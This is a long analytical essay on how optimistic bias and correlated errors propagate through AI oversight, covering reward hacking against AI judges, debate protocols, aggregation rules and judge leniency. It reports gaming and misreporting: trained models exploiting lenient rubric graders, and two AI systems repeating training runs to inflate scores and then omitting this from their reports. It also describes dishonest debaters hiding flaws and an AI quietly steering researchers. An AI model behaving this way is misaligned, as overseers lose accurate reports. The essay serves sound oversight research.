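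Yu and colleagues' remedy resembles shrinking noisier estimates more strongly. They trained a small network on typical answers and used it to lower the scores of unusual ones. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 81.1 per cent, but accuracy on the harder set still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

### Training that creates new options

Best-of-n can choose only from what the model already produces. If a misleading trick appears in one answer in a million, picking the best of 100 can raise its frequency to at most one in 10,000. The gap between score and quality also grows slowly in the bell-curve example, where the best of a million options is overrated only about three times as much as the best of ten. Training has no such limit because it changes the model, so a rare trick that earns high scores can become usual in its answers.

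Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, measures the difference with KL divergence, which is how far a set of outputs has moved from the original. For best-of-n, the divergence can't exceed the logarithm of n, but training can push it higher. Wahi cautions that distance alone doesn't determine the damage, since a small change is enough to cause harm if the judge's mistake already affects common answers.

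Systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep whatever scores best fall between these two cases. Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

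They also found that shrinking each accepted gain, using an estimate from the system's own records, removed most of the average overstatement in the 16-question runs. In particular settings, however, the remaining error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because the four versions shared part of their error. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

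Training against an AI judge can produce a gap that keeps widening. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to a separate set of questions.

At first both scores rose. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. If GPT-4o-mini had been lenient by a fixed amount, the two scores would have moved together. Almost all of its errors favoured the model. The stronger judge isn't a perfect measure of quality, but it wasn't used in training.

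Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger AI judges all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't trend upwards. So the gap can keep growing but doesn't have to, at least over training runs of this length.

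### Scoring by parts

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't by itself change the selection effect. Suppose a report's quality is the sum of ten independent parts, each with a true variance of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.1. The true variance and error variance of the sum are again both 1, so the highest-scoring of ten reports is still overrated by about 1.1. Splitting helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. If it cuts the error variance of each part to 0.025, the overrating falls to about 0.3. But if those smaller errors have a correlation of 0.5 across the parts, they cancel less, and the overrating rises to about 1.4.

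Dividing a report into parts also allows stronger selection. Suppose a report has ten parts, and an overseer has ten versions of each and assembles the report from the best-scored ones. She is in effect choosing from ten billion reports. On average, the result is about 3.4 better than a report assembled at random, but its score also overstates its quality by about 3.4. Training against a rubric may have a similar effect, because the model can raise its score one criterion at a time.

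Yang and colleagues tried to make this harder by randomly dropping some criteria at each training step. Dropping about half raised the stronger judge's score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Dropping similar criteria together worked even better, since otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could keep rewarding the same shortcut.

A rubric can also fail because of what it leaves out, even if the judge applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the better judge to the original model. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

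About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The model had learned to include what the rubric rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on whole-answer scores for comparison, so their result doesn't show that scoring whole answers is safer. A judge of whole answers would also make errors that training could exploit.

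## How errors pass up a tree of judgements

An overseer with lenient assistants won't necessarily reach a lenient verdict, because some rules for aggregating the leaf judgements shrink their errors and others enlarge them. The truth of the third premise, that recursive oversight inherits the optimism of project estimates, therefore depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the judges.

### When every part must pass

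Suppose an AI system's research report is based on contaminated data. The contamination shows in five places, such as an implausible average in one chapter and a strange bump in a graph in another. A different assistant checks each place, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem. The overseer accepts the report only if all five approve.

If five assistants each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, and their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If the assistants are copies of one model and share a blind spot, they all miss it together 30 per cent of the time.

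A small shared blind spot causes most of this damage. Suppose every assistant is unable to recognise the same 10 per cent of such flaws, and each independently misses 22 per cent of the rest. Each assistant still misses about 30 per cent overall, but a flaw that shows in several places now escapes them all about 10 per cent of the time. Adding a hundred more assistants of the same kind wouldn't bring that below 10 per cent. A flaw that shows in only one place escapes about 30 per cent of the time, however many other parts the overseer has checked.

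The rule also makes the overseer reject sound reports. If ten assistants each object wrongly to 5 per cent of sound parts, she will reject 40 per cent of sound reports. With a hundred assistants she will reject more than 99 per cent, so she will be tempted to relax the rule. If she accepts reports to which only one of the ten assistants objects, she rejects only about 9 per cent of sound reports, but the contaminated data now get through about 3 per cent of the time, even if the assistants' misses are independent. Requiring every part to pass therefore counters optimism only as long as the overseer can tolerate rejecting sound reports.

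### Taking a vote

Instead of dividing the work, the overseer could put the same question to five judges and go with the majority.

| Rule | Chance that each judge misses the flaw | Flaw escapes if misses are independent | Flaw escapes if misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Majority of five | 30% | 16% | 30% |
| Majority of five | 60% | 68% | 60% |

A majority vote moves the result towards what a typical judge would say. If 101 independent judges each miss a flaw 30 per cent of the time, the majority will almost never miss it, but if each misses it 60 per cent of the time, the majority will miss it in about 98 per cent of cases. Voting therefore removes noise but entrenches any systematic error that most judges make.

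An average miss rate can hide this. Suppose three-quarters of flaws are easy and judges miss them 20 per cent of the time, while the rest are hard and judges miss them 60 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is 30 per cent. Someone who knew only that average would expect a majority vote of five judges to cut it to 16 per cent, but the true figure is 21 per cent. Eleven judges would bring it down to 20 per cent, but with very large panels it rises towards 25 per cent, because the panel catches every easy flaw and passes every hard one. About 40 per cent of a large panel would still object to each hard flaw, but an overseer who sees only the majority verdict wouldn't know that.

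### Multiplying the stages of a disaster

Some verdicts are probabilities. Suppose a safety assessor judges that an AI system will cause a disaster only if it has a harmful goal, hides the goal during testing, gains access to important systems, evades the monitors there, and does its damage before anyone shuts it down. The assessor gives each of these five steps a 50 per cent chance, multiplies the probabilities, and reports a risk of 3 per cent.

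Each of those probabilities should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A system that fooled its testers is probably good at fooling monitors too. If the true conditional probabilities are each 80 per cent, the risk is 33 per cent, about ten times the reported figure. Smaller mistakes also build up. Judging each step at 70 per cent instead of 80 gives an overall estimate of 17 per cent, about half the true risk.

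Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts the best-known example, the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75 per cent. The market price is better evidence against Silver's estimate than Trump's win is, since unlikely things happen. It suggests that a candidate who had passed four stages had a much better than even chance of passing each of the others.

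Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* and advised against this style of reasoning altogether. One of his targets was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman's page *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's main diagnosis, that people multiply absolute probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. Even people who know this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a success they are only imagining.

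The chance that five things all happen is exactly the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. People go wrong when they use probabilities that aren't properly conditional on the earlier steps, or when they treat a step as necessary although a disaster could happen without it. For instance, an AI system might do great damage without hiding anything if nobody had tested for the relevant behaviour.

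A chain of stages doesn't always produce a low number either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used one to estimate the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 5 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave his own estimates for three conditions and got 77 per cent. He thought even this was slightly low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy, but he attributed most of the difference between his figure and Carlsmith's to real disagreement about AI. That seems right, and if so, Yudkowsky's advice seems too sweeping. An assessor who refuses to list the stages has to guess the overall probability, and the experiments on unfamiliar quantities suggest that such guesses are often worse.

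Underrating each stage is optimistic only if the chain leads to something bad. If a report is sound only when ten separate findings hold, low figures for the findings make the overseer too suspicious. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite problem with lists of alternatives. If any one of five independent routes leads to disaster and each has a 2 per cent chance, the total risk is about 10 per cent. An assessor who gives each route 10 per cent will report 41 per cent. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the assessor has listed steps or routes, and on whether they lead to success or failure.

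### Making a team as reliable as its members

Paul Christiano was working on how errors spread in 2016, two years before he and his colleagues published iterated amplification. A team of AI agents can do more than a single agent can, but it also has more ways to fail. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of behaving badly, and one bad agent can ruin the result, the team fails about 10 per cent of the time. If each of the ten is a team of ten, the failure rate rises to about 63 per cent.

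Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for bringing the failure rate back down. He proposed having three agents discuss the problem and each suggest an action. Each agent then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most popular. With a 1 per cent failure rate, the chance that two or more agents are bad is only about 0.03 per cent. There is a 3 per cent chance that exactly one is bad, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good agents can recognise each other's suggestions as good. If they always can, the failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

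Three agents who discuss a question and vote on the answer may not be able to correct one another's errors. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with good answers can't agree on which to adopt, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others can also sway the discussion, and arguing leaves all three less time to think about the problem.

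The scheme also assumes that failures are random and that any agent might fail on any question. When most agents get a question wrong, the vote makes failure more likely, as it did for the judges with a 60 per cent miss rate. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, but they are the main problem when estimates are systematically optimistic, because a bias is a mistake that many judges make on the same kind of question.

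### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can avoid some of these difficulties when an opponent is able to point to the faulty part of an argument, since the judge then needn't examine every part. But Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error.

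They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. An honest debater can show that a reliable test identifies the number as composite. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues in two steps that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one step is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are. She can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

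Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this example, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, and Barnes and Christiano described a general recipe for making dishonest ones. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, either he is defending something true or he has collected so many false assumptions that he can prove almost anything from them.

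Honest arguments can look much the same. Two honest answers to the physics questions had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. She will find the false step 2 per cent of the time. The other 98 per cent of the time, she will check only true steps and judge them all correctly. If she accepts every argument in which she finds no flaw, she will accept 98 per cent of false arguments like this one. If she rejects every argument that might hide a flaw, she will also reject many true ones. Her optimism or pessimism comes from how she handles doubt, even if her leaf judgements are unbiased.

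Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. They doubted that either kind could justify many important decisions.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. If the prover gets the direction right, it is rewarded more the further off the figure is, and it is penalised if it gets the direction wrong. They repeat this with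 the chosen claim, and after the last round a human judges a claim small enough to settle directly.

Hiding a flaw among the parts of an argument defeated honest debaters in 2020, but it now gives the prover almost no advantage. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, nine of them true, and neither AI knows which one is false. The estimator gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover has to pick one part, and it is probably true, in which case the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's figure will be off by about one point at most.

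Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. They also proved that an honest estimator, using a comparable amount of computing, can on average hold off a dishonest prover even if the prover's argument isn't stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing when each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that most published studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

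The stability condition matters for the rule that every part must pass. If a conclusion needs all of 100 parts to be true, ρ is 100. A 1 per cent chance of error in each part could then overturn the conclusion every time, if exactly one part was always wrong. The protocol is designed not to rely on arguments like this. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the overseer too pessimistic rather than too optimistic.

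The guarantees also require high accuracy and a lot of computation from the estimator. On a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1, the reward promised to an honest prover is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 4,096, and the estimator has to be accurate enough to detect a reward that small. The paper's bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts at each level, which is about a billion for ten parts. These are worst-case figures and real systems might do much better, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

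The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each answer given the others, instead of the probability of each answer on its own. Three of the authors found the mistake, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. The researchers were experts, and every step of their long argument had looked sound, which shows how easily such a flaw can go unnoticed.

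Even the corrected protocol treats the human's final judgement as the truth. It protects against a prover who hides a flaw among correct judgements, but if people judge the smallest claims too generously, it will train AI systems to do the same.

### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving has sketched a way to handle biased human judges. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, say 1 per cent, but nothing about which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob supplies a rule that marks questions on which the judge supposedly can't be trusted. The rule may mark at most a share ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches one, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

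If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that would survive mistakes in any 1 per cent of the judge's answers, whether the mistakes were random or all leaned the same way. This makes the scheme one of the few that deals directly with systematic optimism in leaf judgements. For example, a judge who was too generous about citations would do no harm if citations made up less than 1 per cent of the questions, because a winning argument would still hold with all her verdicts on citations reversed.

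Irving pointed out that "1 per cent of questions" is ambiguous. People may be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the unusual questions that people get wrong. The judge would then be wrong most of the time, even though the error rate on ordinary questions was still 1 per cent.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could set ε. Measuring how often judges are wrong requires correct answers to compare with theirs, and nobody has those for many of the questions that matter. Irving suggested two methods. On some questions, a larger team with more time and expertise will give better answers than a single judge, so the difference between them gives some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it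 slightly. He admitted that this second method would set ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe, and he had a low opinion of it.

His first answer partly solves the problem, though it can't reveal a mistake that the larger team shares. His second gives no protection against optimism if the highest workable ε is below the judges' true error rate, and developers couldn't tell whether it was.

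Raising ε also has a drawback. If Bob may overrule the judge on 1 per cent of all possible questions about computer programs, he can overrule every answer that bears on the program being debated, because a debate about one program uses only a tiny fraction of those questions. Alice could then win only if she could prove her case without the judge's help.

### Adding up favourable evidence

Judging whether a new AI model is safe will usually require someone to combine many separate studies. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 paper on automated alignment research warned that ten favourable papers can be much weaker evidence than they look if they all rest on the same assumption.

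Suppose an assessor begins with even odds on whether a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, and its probability falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers assume the same theory of how AI models behave. After reading them, the assessor still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and she returns to even odds. The chance of scheming is then 10 per cent of one-half, plus 90 per cent of 0.1 per cent, which comes to about 5 per cent. That is about 50 times the previous figure, although every result is honestly and correctly reported. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave the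 chance at about 5 per cent.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such correlation. AI agents share weights and training data, the people reviewing their work share human biases, and the whole research effort shares methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but comparing papers two at a time won't reveal all of them. Groups of papers can be connected in the same way as these three facts about two coin tosses: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

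The links can also appear suddenly. Several papers might set aside the possibility that a model could interfere with its own training. If the next model learns to do that, their conclusions all fail at once, and an assessor who treated them as independent would have no warning.

Relying on a few key papers would make the links easier to trace. But if an AI agent chooses the papers, the assessor has to trust its judgement of which ones matter, and that may be no easier for her to check than the whole collection.

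Pfau, who also worked on the institute's paper, had described a similar problem the year before in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025). In the scenario, an AI system gives a team of researchers answers that are each reasonable but together lead the team away from a line of research the system knows about. Judging the answers one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because no single answer is at fault.

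According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods have no good solution to this problem. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if the steps are true, but a safety assessment combines probabilities, and the overseer needs to know how they depend on one another. Some parts will also remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. The paper suggests borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts sometimes draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. GAO's advice to link each risk to every cost it affects follows the same idea, but it works only for links someone has thought of.

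This is the strongest theoretical support for the third premise, since shared assumptions can make the combined verdict far too favourable even when the parts contain no optimism. The mechanism differs from the one in project estimates, where correlation between costs widened the range of the total but left its average unchanged. Here, an assessor who overlooks correlation becomes too confident in whichever conclusion the evidence supports. Her error is optimistic only because the studies she receives are favourable, and ten unfavourable papers with a shared mistake would make her far too pessimistic.

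### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against expecting errors to pile up. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it. Advanced AI models working alone had failed almost every time beyond about six disks.

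Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate AI agent, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. For each move, they sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. They threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often signalled confused reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

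If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose each vote is wrong one time in 1,000, roughly the rate measured for answers of normal length. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per step. Splitting the task as finely as possible made the errors easy to remove, which is almost the reverse of the expected pattern.

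The result depended on several favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Every step had a single correct answer, so the votes were easy to count. The right answer also had to be more likely than any wrong one. If p were 0.4, voting until one answer led by three would give the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would reduce that to less than 2 per cent.

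The errors also had to be nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But during the full run, some steps produced two wrong votes in a row more often than chance would explain, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Throwing out the suspicious answers reduced these shared errors, which Meyerson and colleagues thought might be critical on long tasks. They warned that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail.

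An overseer reviewing a research report has few of these advantages. She has no complete list of checks, and reasonable judges can disagree about whether a conclusion follows from the data. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that any computable problem can be split recursively so that each piece needs far less working memory. But the split may need an enormous number of levels, and the proof uses a model built to answer every piece correctly, so it doesn't cover wrong answers.

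Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same combination of splitting and voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces have to change places, and again supplied the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini model solved 76 per cent of puzzles that needed 143 moves and none that needed 195. It was almost always right on most moves, but it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. It often made these errors because it dropped a piece when copying out a long row of identical ones.

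So a system that can make a million moves in one puzzle may fail within 200 moves in another, and its average accuracy wouldn't show the difference. The few questions that an overseer's judges usually get wrong matter more to her than how well they do on the rest.

Pushkin and Abbé overcame many of the hard moves by splitting the task less finely. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves in one go, from both the current position and the previous one, and the system combined the predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate on the 195-move puzzle from zero to 76 per cent, but used nearly five times as much computation as voting alone. The hard moves also differed between models, so a panel of several models might share fewer errors than many copies of one.

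However, the remedy starts only when the votes on a move differ. On the longest puzzles, votes from GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model were so often unanimous for a wrong move that the method would almost never have succeeded. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes per move to 70 to get enough disagreement to trigger the second look.

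## What is known about bias in judges of AI work

A tree of judgements does the most harm when its judges tend to pass bad work and tend to pass the same bad work as each other. Researchers have measured both tendencies in AI models, and the first in people as well. But many studies report only how often a judge is right, which doesn't show whether its mistakes are lenient or harsh.

Two judges can be equally accurate but biased in different directions. Suppose each reads 100 correct solutions and 100 flawed ones. The first passes 90 of the correct solutions and 30 of the flawed ones, and the second passes 70 and 10. Both are right 80 per cent of the time, but the first passes three times as many flawed solutions. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to tell correct solutions from flawed ones in fields including medicine and mathematics. Their main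 results combine both kinds of mistake into one score, so they don't show whether the models were more prone to pass flawed solutions or reject correct ones. The study is more useful for assessing whether the models could identify the actual error, which matters because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason.

### Passing bad work

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found clear leniency in AI judges of feedback on school programming. In the study, 14 AI models commented on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that wasn't in the program. All 14 models then judged the comments.

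Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments, but they typically rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

The bias towards acceptance would not have been obvious from overall accuracy, because only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96 per cent of valid comments and rejects 25 per cent of invalid ones is right about 91 per cent of the time, while a judge that accepts every comment without reading it is right 92.5 per cent of the time.

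The same judge would rate about 94 per cent of the comments valid, only two points above the true figure. If half the comments were invalid and its error rates stayed the same, it would still rate about 86 per cent valid. Leniency of this kind therefore distorts the average much more when the work is bad than when it is good.

One judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much stricter. It rejected 53.5 per cent of the invalid comments, but also 16 per cent of the valid ones. On this mix of comments, it would put the valid share at about 81 per cent, more than 11 points too low, while still passing nearly half of the invalid comments. The largest error any judge made about a model's overall quality was also an underestimate. That judge put the valid share of the model's comments at 75.2 per cent, while the experts put it at 92.8 per cent.

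The newest judges in that study date from the first half of 2025, and AI models have since become far better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many of the errors in policy research papers AI models could detect. The best models found about 30 per cent at the start of an 18-month period and five in six by February 2026. In July 2026 one model found 99 per cent, on a test set with a single error per paper. A model that objected to everything would also find every error, so this figure should be read alongside a false-alarm rate, which the two economists measured on an earlier model. Still, AI judges clearly need not reject as little work as they did in 2025.

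The task may explain part of the difference. Jain's judges had to label a comment valid or invalid, whereas these models had to search for errors, and the experiments on naming possible faults suggest that searching for faults makes them easier to notice.

Recent models can still be lenient where the standard is harder to apply. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade legal documents against lists of professional criteria. The model counted as met 33 per cent of the criteria that expert lawyers had marked as unmet.

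### People checking an AI's answers

Human overseers have a different reason to be lenient, which is that the AI usually knows more than they do. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people who could chat with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The people seemed to be catching the model's mistakes, which looked encouraging for oversight.

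Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On exam-style factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People who sent none did best. This fits a strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy would do better than either the person or the model alone, without anyone assessing the model's arguments.

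The message counts are weak evidence on their own, since people probably sent more messages about harder questions and got more of those wrong anyway. The pattern was also absent on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they could seldom have known the answer themselves. People may still have used the strategy, but it is a flawed form of oversight, because an overseer who accepts every answer she can't judge will accept all the mistakes among them. Such answers will become a larger share of the total as AI systems take on harder work.

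Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, but the people using it were right 69 per cent. Those who first saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

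Participants in the main experiment had far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look into.

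GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74 per cent without the suggested questions and 73 per cent with them, so they would have done about as well by copying the AI's answers.

The probabilities participants gave show a bias toward GPT-4's answers that the accuracy figures don't show. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped somewhat. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

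People who research an answer should find evidence against it more often when it is wrong. A well-calibrated person's confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall on average, even though finding nothing against an answer is some evidence that it is right. The rise in confidence in wrong answers is thus a case of optimism in people overseeing an AI.

It is less certain that confirmation bias caused this. All participants saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so there was no comparison group that judged the same questions without it. Web pages that mislead a non-expert about surgery might do so even if no AI had given the same wrong answer first. There were also only 12 such questions, all in fields most participants didn't know.

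In the planning experiments, observers predicted that other people would finish later than they did. The participants judging GPT-4's work were also outsiders, with no stake in it being right, but their judgments still favored it. If oversight is optimistic, the cause is more likely to be trust in a usually reliable source than a planner's attachment to her own plan.

### The AI's account of its own work

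An overseer often starts from the AI's own report of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two such reports that misled their readers. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a method of training AI models as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower method, and Fable achieved none.

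Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which is an example of the selection effect. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

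Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue. This matters for oversight by parts because an assistant checking the reports sentence by sentence might have passed every one. The researchers found the problem by going through the experiments themselves.

This evidence comes from one task and two reports, and it measured those who did the work rather than those who judged it, but another test of AI research had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents spent six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but misjudged what would count as publishable research. The researchers who had written the original papers, and so were unusually well placed to judge, rejected both results.

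### Shared mistakes

Lenient judges do more harm when they miss the same mistakes, as the 14 judges in Jain's study often did. In that study, 26 per cent of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently missed 80 per cent of the invalid comments, only about 4 per cent would have got past all of them. A majority vote caught 19 per cent of the invalid comments, no better than a typical judge alone. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 31 per cent.

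Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They took pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and checked how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

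Even unrelated models would share more mistakes than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models also made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or shared a design. More accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain a little of that last result, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

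Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure compares their agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

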